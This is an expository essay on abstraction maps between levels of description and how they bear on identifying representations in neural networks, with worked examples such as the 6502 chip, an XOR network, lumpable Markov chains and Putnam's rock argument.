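# Abstraction mappings between levels of description, and how they identify representations in neural networks

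## Levels of description and neural networks

An abstraction mapping is a rule that translates a detailed description of a system into a simpler one. Physicists use one when they replace the motions of many molecules with a single temperature. Engineers use one when they refer to a number in a computer's memory and leave out the voltages that hold it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use these mappings because they can record every number inside a trained network and still not know what procedure it carries out. A mapping lets them propose a procedure and specify which internal numbers it involves. Philosophers call the same relation implementation, and have argued for decades about what must be true of a physical system, such as a brain, for it to carry out a given computation.

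### One processor, two descriptions

The MOS 6502 and the nearly identical 6507 were the processors in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 group photographed the 6507's silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulator based on that wiring. The simulator outputs the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

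A student of electrical engineering learns a much shorter description of the same chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, then either changes its internal state or interacts with the outside world. It keeps this state in registers, small stores that hold one byte each. If register A holds 3, register B holds 5, and the instruction is to add them, the arithmetic unit produces 8.

A *state* lists the values of all a system's variables at one moment, and a *state sequence* lists the states the system passes through, in order. In the detailed account, which describes the low-level system, a state consists of thousands of voltages. The engineer's account is a high-level description of that system, in which a state is a handful of whole numbers between 0 and 255.

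An *abstraction map* connects the two levels of description. For one register, the map converts the voltages on the eight wires that carry the register's contents into digits, 1 for high and 0 for low, and treats the eight digits as a binary number. The map is a function τ from low-level states to high-level states. It is usually many-to-one, because a voltage can drift a little, and the rest of the chip can be in any state, without changing the number in the register. The low-level states that τ maps to the same high-level state h form a *cell*, written τ⁻¹(h). A single register gives 256 cells, while 3,510 on-off switches allow up to 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations, so most of these cells are enormous. A description that treats each cell as one state is a coarse-graining.

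While a wire is switching, its voltage is neither high nor low, so the map assigns it no value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows for this by using partial maps, which leave some low-level states without a high-level counterpart, though every high-level state must have at least one corresponding low-level state. The two descriptions also differ in time scale. Adding 3 and 5 is one step for the engineer and a long series of voltage changes for the simulator.

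Nothing so far rules out maps that seem useless. For example, a function could sort the chip's states into two cells by whether the number of switched-on transistors is even or odd, but knowing that the number is even now gives no hint of whether it will be even or odd next. The engineer's description, by contrast, has a property called closure, which means that the current register contents, together with the instruction and any data it brings in, determine the next register contents.

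Cognitive scientists often sort descriptions into three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the computational level as giving the goal of the process and why that goal is appropriate, the algorithmic level as giving the procedure and the form of its inputs and outputs, and the implementation level as giving the physical realisation. These levels are distinct from the sizes of components, though the two are easy to confuse. One can ask about goal, procedure and realisation for a transistor, for a logic gate built from a few transistors, or for an adder built from gates. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) makes the same point about brains, where each level of neural organisation can be studied at each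 level of explanation.

### Connectionist networks

A connectionist network, or neural network, is a large number of simple units joined by connections. The entry on connectionism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the units into three classes: input units that receive information, output units that give the result, and hidden units in between. Each unit takes in numbers and produces one number, its *activation*. It multiplies each incoming number xᵢ by a *weight* wᵢ, adds up the products together with a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

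a = f(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Units are usually arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A *forward pass* is the calculation of an output from an input, layer by layer.

A network with nine weights and biases can illustrate all of this. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a solution with two hidden units. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1, and the hidden biases are 0 and −1. The weights from the hidden units to the output unit are 1 and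 −2, and the output bias is 0.

| Input | Sums at the hidden units | Hidden activations after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0, −1 | [0, 0] | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 1, 0 | [1, 0] | 1 |
| [1, 0] | 1, 0 | [1, 0] | 1 |
| [1, 1] | 2, 1 | [2, 1] | 0 |

For the input [1, 1], each hidden unit receives 1 + 1 = 2. The second unit's bias reduces its sum to 1, and the output unit computes 2 − 2·1 = 0. The inputs [0, 1] and [1, 0] produce the same hidden activations, so from the hidden layer onwards the network cannot distinguish between them. Jurafsky and Martin describe the hidden layer as forming a representation of the input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) likewise wrote in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and has only the coding that the outside world supplies.

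The XOR network merges two inputs because of its weights, whereas an abstraction map merges states because a researcher has chosen to treat them as one. The two kinds of merging may coincide, but they don't always, which makes interpretability research much harder.

The network above is *feedforward*, meaning that its connections form no cycles, and its state sequence is one pass through the layers. A *recurrent* network has cycles, so its activations at each step depend on both the new input and its activations at the previous step. For example, suppose a single unit adds each new input to its previous activation. If it starts at 0 and receives 1, 0, 1, its activations are 1, 1, 2. An abstraction map could send every even activation to one state and every odd activation to another, and the resulting two-state description would show whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The transformer,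 the design behind most current language models, has no cycles within a forward pass, but the software around it adds each word the model produces to the input for the next pass.

### Local and distributed encoding

In the processor it is obvious which wires to look at, because engineers laid them out for the purpose, but nobody lays out the hidden units of a trained network that way. The simplest arrangement would be one unit for each thing the network has to deal with, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

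In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that four units represent chimpanzees as [1, 1, 1, 0] and gorillas as [1, 1, 0, 1], where the first two units are active for every ape. Training on the chimpanzee fact adds 0.1 to the connection from each active unit to a unit for liking onions. The input to the onion unit then rises by 0.3 for chimpanzees and by 0.2 for gorillas, although the network was taught nothing about gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the connections from the two shared units, and the expectation that gorillas like onions falls again. With one unit per animal, learning about one animal would not affect the others without some extra process.

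Generalisation of this kind is a reason to expect distributed encoding in networks that learn, but distributed encoding makes single units hard to interpret. Suppose two units encode the quantities p and q, with activations p + q and p − q. Neither unit alone gives p, but half the sum of their activations does. The pair of activations can also be written as p times the vector [1, 1] plus q times the vector [1, −1], so each quantity has its own direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis in much this way, with a hidden state h encoding concepts C₁ to Cₙ as the sum of one vector for each concept.

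Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings, began with individual units that seemed to match visual concepts. Evidence from trained networks then pushed researchers toward directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces this shift, which greatly widens the choice of abstraction maps because a layer has a finite number of units but infinitely many directions.

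Hinton and colleagues saw distributed encoding as a way of implementing the symbolic schemes that psychologists were using at the time, not as a rival to them. They added that the symbolic schemes might capture only the coarse features of what the network can do. In that case, a high-level description could be useful even if it were only approximately true.

### Vehicle and content

The word "representation" can refer to a *vehicle*, the internal state or structure that does the representing, or to its *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. In the processor, the vehicle might be the voltages on eight wires. The abstraction map takes those voltages to the number 3, but the number alone does not determine the content, since a byte with the value 3 may stand for the lives left in one program and for a colour in another.

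Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" in both senses. It can mean a vehicle, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, or a content, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the senses also separates the research questions. Researchers can ask about content, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about real objects or only how words are distributed in text. They can also ask about vehicles, such as whether a single unit or a direction represents the language of a prompt.

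Machine learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for any internal encoding of the input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage for engineering purposes. Philosophers usually require more, because correlation does not settle what a state is about. A state that correlates with dogs will also correlate with the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps with horses seen at dusk. On most accounts, the state must also play the right role in how the system works.

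### Two questions

The even-or-odd map on the processor shows that a valid mapping between levels must be more than a well-defined function, but it is less clear what else is required. The choice of level also matters, because two analysts who describe a network at different levels can give different accounts of it without either being mistaken. For example, earlier studies of small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, disagreed about whether such networks all learn the same thing. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks' circuits do differ, but a more abstract description fits all of them.

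*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the high-level algorithm, and a "where", how the network's activations implement it. A valid mapping may also show where the network's representations are, as this vocabulary suggests, but that claim needs an argument, and much of the dispute about abstraction mappings is over whether anyone has a good one.

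More data would not necessarily explain how a brain or an artificial network works. Geiger and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record and alter every neuron in a brain with unlimited precision, and they cite many authors who held that explanations of thought would still be far off. Researchers who study artificial networks are often in that position already. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the measurements are exact, the experiments repeat perfectly, and the individual operations are fully understood, while the behaviour of the whole remains obscure. A language model could even be written out as a single huge mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this formula would by itself explain nothing about why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

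The processor shows how this can go wrong in practice. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who did not know the chip might well conclude that some of these 385 were specific to Donkey Kong, but they belong to simple parts such as adders, which the games happen to use differently. Every measurement was correct, but the measurements did not supply the missing description in terms of adders and registers.

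Reading information out of a system has a similar weakness. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, because nothing in the pond uses the information in the ripples.

The XOR network's hidden layer has three possible states on the four inputs: [0, 0], [1, 0] and [2, 1]. One abstraction map sends them to 0, 1 and 2, which describes the network as counting how many inputs are on and outputting 1 when the count is one. Another map sends [1, 0] to "different" and the other two states to "same", which describes the network as comparing its inputs and outputting 1 if they differ. Both descriptions predict the output for every input, and they stay correct if someone replaces the hidden activations during one input with those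 from another. The hidden layer might therefore represent a number or a difference. The activations distinguish zero from two, which favours the number, but the output unit gives the same answer in those two cases, although through different sums, which favours the difference. All nine weights and biases are known and the table above lists every activation, so there is nothing left to measure, and any remaining disagreement is about what it takes for a state to represent something.

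## When grouped states follow a rule of their own

Closure, which the engineer's description of the processor has and the even-or-odd map lacks, has an exact definition. Let F be the low-level rule, so that a system in state x moves to state F(x), and let τ be an abstraction map. The map is valid if some high-level rule G satisfies

τ(F(x)) = G(τ(x)) for every state x.

Applying F to a low-level state and then translating the result must give the same high-level state as translating first and then applying G. If the system takes inputs, F and G both depend on the input, and the two results must match for every input. They must also match for states the system does not visit, which fitting a mapping to one run does not guarantee.

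G exists exactly when F never sends two states in the same cell to different cells. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) states this condition as a proposition and adds that G is then unique. If F sends every state in a cell h to the same cell, G(h) must be that cell. If F sends two states in h to different cells, G cannot be a function, because G(h) would need two values.

Dehghani applies this test to a droplet that bounces on a vibrating liquid while the waves from its earlier bounces push it along. The waves store a record of the droplet's path, but Dehghani argues that this counts as computation only if there is also a grouping with closure whose cells are far enough apart that noise does not knock the system from one into another.

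### A counter with eight states

A counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again follows the rule F(n) = n + 1 mod 8. Parity is a valid grouping because every even number moves to an odd one and every odd number to an even one, so G swaps "even" and "odd".

Grouping the states by whether n is at least 4 gives a low cell, {0, 1, 2, 3}, and a high cell, {4, 5, 6, 7}. A counter at 2 moves to 3 and stays in the low cell, but a counter at 3 moves to 4 and leaves it. Someone who knows only that n is low can't say whether it will be low after the next step, so this grouping has no G.

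Closure is a strict condition. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight states into cells, but only four are valid for this counter: a single cell, parity, the remainder after division by 4, and eight separate cells. Under closure, if two numbers that differ by k share a cell, every other pair that differs by k must also share a cell, which rules out almost all the divisions.

The grouping by "at least 4" becomes valid if one high-level step is four low-level steps. Adding 4 takes every low number to a high one and every high number to a low one, so G swaps the two cells. The high-level description leaves out when the change happened within the four steps. A longer step never makes a valid grouping invalid, because if G works for one step, then applying G four times works for four. But it can make the high-level rule trivial, as it does for parity, which never changes over four steps.

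A fixed ratio of four to one works here because the counter is regular. Instructions on the 6502 processor take between two and seven clock cycles, so no single number of cycles corresponds to one instruction. *Research agenda*, Jenner's 2023 proposal for a general theory of how to abstract computations, leaves this problem open. Jenner's example is a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can simulate any other, which needs several steps for each step of the machine it simulates. A commenter suggested requiring only that the low-level system eventually reach a state that corresponds to the next high-level state. Jenner preferred to let the abstraction specify when to apply τ, partly because the states in between may not correspond to anything.

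### Lumpability

A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The condition for grouping the states of such a chain is usually named after John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. For any two cells A and B, all the states in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) give the equivalent condition for chains in continuous time, with rates in place of probabilities, and note that it is necessary and sufficient.

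Consider a chain with three states:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose we group b and c into one cell called "away". Both states return to a with probability 0.4 and stay in the cell with probability 0.6, so the grouping is valid. Only these totals matter, so nothing would change at the high level if c sometimes moved to b instead of staying put.

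Suppose now that c returns to a with probability 0.1 and stays at c with probability 0.9. The grouping fails because the chance of a return depends on whether the chain is in b or c. The next high-level state also depends on earlier high-level states, not just the current one. The chain always goes from a to b, and from b either back to a or on to c. After "a, away", the chain must be in b, so it returns to a with probability 0.4. After "a, away, away", the current high-level state is still "away", but the chain must be in c, so it returns with probability 0.1.

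A modeller may group the states anyway and use an average. Timár and colleagues do this for processes such as epidemics, where the exact chain is too large to handle. With 100 people who are each ill or well, it has 2¹⁰⁰ states. They give every state in a cell equal weight, which minimises the mismatch in the lumpability equation by a standard measure. In the three-state chain, equal weights give a return probability of 0.25, and the simplified chain spends one fifth of its time in a. The real chain spends one eighth of its time there, because it is in c six times as often as in b. Weighting the average by the time spent in each state gives a return probability of 1/7 and corrects the long-run share, but the simplified chain still has the timing wrong, since a return is much more likely just after the chain has left a. Timár and colleagues point out that the approximation improves as the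 totals within each cell become more alike.

### Treating histories as states

Another way to deal with a failed grouping is to enlarge the high-level state to include whatever part of the past still matters. James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others developed this idea, called computational mechanics. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) set out its main definition in *Software in the natural world*. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and each class of equivalent histories is a *causal state*. The causal states always form a Markov chain, and they are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive power. The causal states and their transition probabilities make up an ε-machine.

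In the failed three-state example, the high-level histories fall into three classes: the chain is in state a now, left it one step ago, or left it at least two steps ago. These classes correspond exactly to a, b and c, so the history restores the distinction that the grouping removed.

The repair can require infinitely many high-level states, even when the low-level chain has only three. Suppose we change the chain so that it moves from a to b or c with equal probability, then stays there until it returns to a. As before, the probability of a return is 0.4 from b and 0.1 from c. An observer who sees only "a" and "away" should put the probability of a return at 0.25 after one step away, 0.22 after two and about 0.19 after three, because a long absence makes c more likely. The probability keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it, so each length of absence is a separate causal state. Even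 with all these states, the high-level description gives worse predictions than someone who can tell b from c could make.

The definition of causal states groups histories by what they predict, so the word "causal" also needs some care. Rosas and colleagues note that these states support claims about what would happen under an intervention only if the observer sees the whole system. Otherwise they are a best guess from the available data.

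### Finding the coarsest valid grouping

Often a researcher knows which output a high-level description should preserve but doesn't know which states can safely share a cell. For a finite system, a procedure called partition refinement finds the answer:

1. Put two states in the same cell if they give the same output.
2. Look for a cell whose states move to different cells, and split it according to where they go.
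3. Repeat until no cell needs splitting.

Suppose the counter has a light that is on when n is a multiple of 4. The starting cells are {0, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7}. In the second cell, only 3 and 7 lead into {0, 4}, so they become a separate cell. Of the remaining states, only 2 and 6 lead into {3, 7}, which gives the cells {2, 6} and {1, 5}. Now all the states in each cell lead to the same next cell, so the procedure stops. The coarsest valid description of this system is a counter with four states.

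The procedure separates two states only when it must. It starts by separating states with different outputs, which every valid grouping must do. After that, it separates two states only when they move into cells that already had to be separate, so no valid grouping could put them together. Each split adds a cell, so a system with N states needs fewer than N splits. For a Markov chain, step 2 splits a cell whenever its states have different total probabilities of moving into some cell. Jenner confirms in a note added to *Research agenda* that there is always a unique minimal abstraction that preserves a chosen piece of information about the output.

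The procedure can end with no states grouped together. If the light is on when n is at least 4, the procedure first separates 3 and 7 from their cells, then 2 and 6, then 1 and 5, leaving eight cells of one state each. Predicting that light at every step therefore requires the whole counter. Jenner expects exact closure to have this effect often, because a single exception is enough to force a split. The procedure as described is also impractical for a large neural network, because it works through a list of states, and no one can list all the states of such a network.

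### Valid maps that explain nothing

Two abstraction maps are valid for every system. The identity map puts each state in its own cell, so G is just F and nothing is simplified. The one-cell map puts all the states in a single cell, which G maps to itself, and keeps no information. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, raise the one-cell map as a difficulty for theories that judge a high-level description only by whether it is consistent with the low-level one.

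Jenner proposes two further requirements: the abstraction should be as small as possible by some measure, and it should help to predict particular aspects of the output. These exclude the identity map and the one-cell map, but not the "black box" abstraction, one of Jenner's own examples, which maps each state of a computation to its eventual output. While a processor is adding 3 and 5, for example, every state maps to 8, and G leaves the 8 as it is. The map has closure, is small, and predicts the output perfectly, but it doesn't show how the processor adds, because whoever applies τ has to do the addition. Jenner acknowledges that further criteria may be needed to get abstractions that reflect a computation's structure.

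### Choosing a level by effective information

If several levels of description are valid, some measure of quality might identify the best one. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure called effective information. If an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and watches one step each time, the effective information is the average number of bits that the next state gives about the state the experimenter chose. It is high when different states lead reliably to different results. According to Liu and Zhang, Hoel and colleagues showed that a coarse-grained model can have more effective information than the detailed model it came from.

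A system with four states can show the effect. From p, q or r, the system moves to p, q or r with probability 1/3 each, and once in s it stays there. If the experimenter sets the four states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in three cases out of four and none in the fourth, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Grouping p, q and r into one cell gives two high-level states that never change, so the effective information rises to 1 bit, making the simpler description better by this measure.

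One objection is that the gain comes from the experimenter, not the system. At the low level the experimenter sets s a quarter of the time, and at the high level half the time. If the high-level experiment also uses s a quarter of the time, its result falls to 0.81 bits and the advantage disappears. A defender can reply that anyone who tests a high-level variable should try its values equally often, as in any balanced experiment. That is reasonable, but it makes the preferred level depend partly on a convention for running experiments.

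Effective information and closure can also disagree. Suppose r moves to s one time in a hundred, and otherwise to p, q or r with equal probability. The grouping is no longer lumpable, since only r can leave the cell, but with averaged transition probabilities it still scores about 0.98 bits, against 0.8 for the detailed chain. Parity is a valid description of the eight-state counter, yet it scores 1 bit against 3 for the full counter, so choosing by effective information would mean keeping all eight states.

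### Choosing levels by closure

Rosas and colleagues start from the comparison between software and hardware. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on the details of the transistors. They define three ways in which a high-level sequence can be self-contained in this sense:

- *Informational closure*: the sequence's own history predicts its future as well as the full low-level history does.
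- *Causal closure*: the distinctions between low-level histories that matter for the high-level future are all available from the high-level history. Formally, the causal states computed from the two kinds of history match one to one.
- *Computational closure*: merging causal states of the low-level system gives the causal states of the high-level sequence.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. When the high-level state is a function of the current low-level state, each implies computational closure, but computational closure doesn't imply either of them.

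Because these conditions refer to whole histories, a grouping can satisfy them without being lumpable. For example, when the chain always goes from a to b, its sequence of "a" and "away" is not a Markov chain, but anyone who has watched since the last visit to a knows whether the chain is in b or c, so the low-level history adds nothing. If a instead leads to b or c at random, the grouping fails. Grouping the counter by "at least 4" passes, since an observer can eventually work out n from the history, but its causal states are all eight states of the counter. Rosas and colleagues would class this as the same computation as the full counter, so the grouping offers no simplification.

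Their examples include a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule out of n moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion arrangements. Grouping them by z, the number of molecules in the left chamber, leaves 41 states. At each step, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, regardless of which molecules are in which chamber, so the grouping is lumpable. For a given z, choosing which molecules are in the left chamber gives no extra control over future values of z.

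Another example is a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns and can recover one from a damaged copy. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and the weight between two units depends on how often they agree across the stored patterns. The high-level description has one number for each pattern, the overlap, which is 1 if the current activity matches the pattern exactly and −1 if it is the exact opposite. The total input to a unit is the sum, over the patterns, of the overlap times that unit's value in the pattern. The overlaps alone therefore determine each unit's chance of being on at the next step, and thus the probabilities of the next overlaps. So a network of 1,000 units with five stored patterns has a valid description in five numbers. The proof relies on the designer having chosen the patterns and built the weights from them. For a network whose weights come from training,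 someone would first have to find the right high-level variables.

Several valid levels can be nested. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random through a network whose nodes form tightly linked communities. The walker's current community is enough to predict the next one, and the sequence of sizes of the communities it visits is also self-contained. In general, the closed groupings form a lattice, ordered by coarseness from the identity map to the one-cell map.

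Counting every closed grouping as a level gives too many levels. If half of a system is pure noise, that half is closed, because nothing predicts the noise better than its own past does. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts separately. Rosas and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing ε-machines instead of groupings. Noise has only one causal state, as the one-cell map does, so it adds no new level. The two copies have the same ε-machine, so they count as one level.

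They illustrate the same point with cellular automata, rows of cells that hold 0 or 1 and update together. Under rule 150, each new cell is the sum of the old cell and its two neighbours, modulo 2. Every old cell contributes to three new ones, so the row's parity never changes and preserves one bit of information about the starting row. Under rule 60, each new cell is the sum of two old cells, modulo 2. Every old cell contributes to two new ones, so the parity is even from the first update onwards. Parity is closed under both rules, but it carries information only under rule 150.

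*Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, questions whether these closures have much to do with novelty, which is another way of defining emergence. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that ε-machines are difficult to estimate from data on large systems. Their method also returns an ordered collection of levels, from the full system to a single state, and the choice among them still depends on what someone wants to predict or control. Liu and Zhang think this is unavoidable. They observe that different measures of emergence can rank the same system differently, and they define emergence only relative to a chosen property and a chosen coarse-graining. This seems right for the examples above, since effective information gives a single answer only after someone has chosen how often to set each state.

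### Abstractions as structure-preserving maps

Closure for deterministic systems and lumpability for random ones look like two versions of one condition. Jenner uses category theory to make this precise in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*. Systems differ in what one step produces, but a map τ that translates single states extends in a standard way to whatever the step produces.

| Kind of system | Result of one step | How τ translates the result |
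|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | one state | translate the state |
| Several possible next states | a set of states | translate every member of the set |
| Random | a probability for each state | add up the probabilities in each cell |
| Controlled by an agent's actions | one state for each action | translate the state for each action |

In every row, stepping and then translating must give the same result as translating and then stepping. For random systems, this requirement is exactly lumpability. Mathematicians call a set with a step of this kind a coalgebra, and a map that satisfies the requirement a morphism, or structure-preserving map. An algebra's operation goes in the opposite direction, from a combination of elements to a single element, as when addition takes two numbers to one. Parity preserves the structure of addition, since the parities of two whole numbers determine the parity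 of their sum.

Jenner likes the framework mainly because familiar examples fit it and new choices of step tend to produce sensible abstractions. For an image classifier, where the step goes from an image to a label, a valid abstraction of the image keeps enough information to determine the label. Jenner also lists reasons for doubt. Most of the content can be stated without category theory, just in terms of which states share a cell, and not every diagram of this form is worth calling an abstraction. The framework may also address only half of what makes neural networks hard to understand. It offers a way to make a large system smaller, but does little about the fact that people find weights an unnatural format to think in.

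The sharpest disagreement is over whether abstractions need to be exact. Rounding to whole numbers is a useful abstraction of arithmetic, but it doesn't preserve addition: 0.4 + 0.4 rounds to 1, while rounding first gives 0 + 0 = 0. A commenter on *Research agenda* argued that nearly all useful abstractions are inexact in this way, and that a safety result that depends on exact agreement has perhaps a 20% chance of being useful. Jenner agreed that almost every abstraction of a real network will be inexact, but thought that many of the hard problems, such as finding good abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case and are easier to study there. Jenner later became more sceptical of this style of research, writing in *ejenner's shortform* that an early period of purely conceptual work, without collaborators or good mentorship, had not been "time well spent in expectation".

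## Why matching one sequence of states is not enough

If we check closure on only one run of a system, we can make a mapping fit almost anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam built an argument about minds on this fact. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives each state's successor.

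The proof threatens the popular view that having the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. As Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, if that view is true and every physical system has every such structure, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that the view was wrong.

### A rock that runs an automaton

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes the proof at length and reconstructs it. The automaton alternates between two states, A and B, in the sequence A B A B A B A, and the system is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

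1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks in its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Let s1 be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through A B A B A B A.
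4. Each state causes the next. Someone who knew the rock's total state, the laws of nature and everything that acts on the rock from outside could work out what it would do.
5. A system implements an automaton if, under some mapping, its states cause one another in the order that the automaton's table gives. The rock therefore implements this automaton.

The rock's states can be mapped to those of any automaton. If the automaton cycles through red, green and amber, s1, s4 and s7 go in the red cell, s2 and s5 in the green cell, and s3 and s6 in the amber cell. Whoever draws up the mapping works out what the automaton would do and then labels the rock's states to match.

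Searle makes a similar claim in less detail in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002, first printed in 1990). He says that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

The state "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" has the same form as the even cell of the eight-state counter, {0, 2, 4, 6}, and parity is a valid description of the counter. So we can't reject the state just because it is a disjunction. Chalmers does not rely on that objection either, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could support it.

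### The premise that fails

The mistake is in step 5, which is based only on what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. The counter moves from an even number to an odd one regardless of how it reached the even number. Chalmers likewise requires that if the rock were in state A, it would move to state B, regardless of how it reached A. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, even for the transitions it went through.

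Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The rock would have been slightly cooler, and its total state might have belonged to none of the seven sets. The mapping would then have assigned it no state. Step 4 leaves out this possibility by assuming that we know everything that acts on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers regards this as cheating, because fixing all the later influences comes close to fixing the later state.

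The run may also leave out part of the automaton's table. Suppose the table includes two more transitions, from C to D and from D to C. The rock never enters C or D, and Putnam's mapping doesn't specify which physical states would count as either. The claim that the rock moved to D whenever it was in C is true only because the rock was never in C. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton, and the system to be such that it would make each transition in the table if it were in the relevant state. Putnam's rock matches a *trace*, the sequence of states from one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

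Putnam had anticipated an appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. He replied that such claims depend on which possible situations are most similar to the real one, and that this similarity is too vague. Chalmers answers that his requirement doesn't depend on similarity. It applies to all situations, or perhaps most, in which the system is in state A, much as the law of gravity applies to any two masses.

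Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that every open physical system implements one trace of an automaton. This raises the question of whether one trace could be enough for a mind. According to Chalmers, the philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a system could change the system's conscious experience, which suggests that unused possibilities don't matter. Chalmers replies that a videotape of his life could go through the right sequence without being a cognitive system. The question is easier if the aim is to explain how a system works. Matching one trace is not enough for that, because it gives no information about what the system would do with a different input.

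Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation that emphasises causal relations among program states could probably exclude the wall. But he also objects that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0, so a system computes only relative to someone who assigns those labels. Chalmers agrees that people choose among descriptions, since most systems implement more than one automaton, but he insists that whether a given description fits is objective.

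Suppose a logic gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. But no choice of labels makes it compute XOR. The gate outputs one voltage for three of the four input pairs and the other voltage for the fourth, while XOR outputs 1 for two pairs and 0 for the other two.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose a system contains a clock, a part that steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something that would serve, such as marks on a rock for the dial. For the automaton with states A, B, C and D, the mapping could be:

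| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system alternates between A and B. If the dial were at 2, the system would alternate between C and D. So as long as the clock never runs out of states, every transition in the automaton's table would happen if the system were in the relevant state. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so every system with a clock and a dial implements all of them. The mapping has closure, but we learn from it only that the system has a clock and a dial.

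Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong models of a mind. Each state of such an automaton has only one successor, so it follows a fixed path that eventually repeats, whereas a person responds differently to different circumstances.

### Adding inputs

When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input. For example, an automaton might record whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. A clock can't implement this automaton, because the clock moves from its first state to its second whatever the input is. If the first state means "even", the second would have to mean "even" after a 0 and "odd" after a 1.

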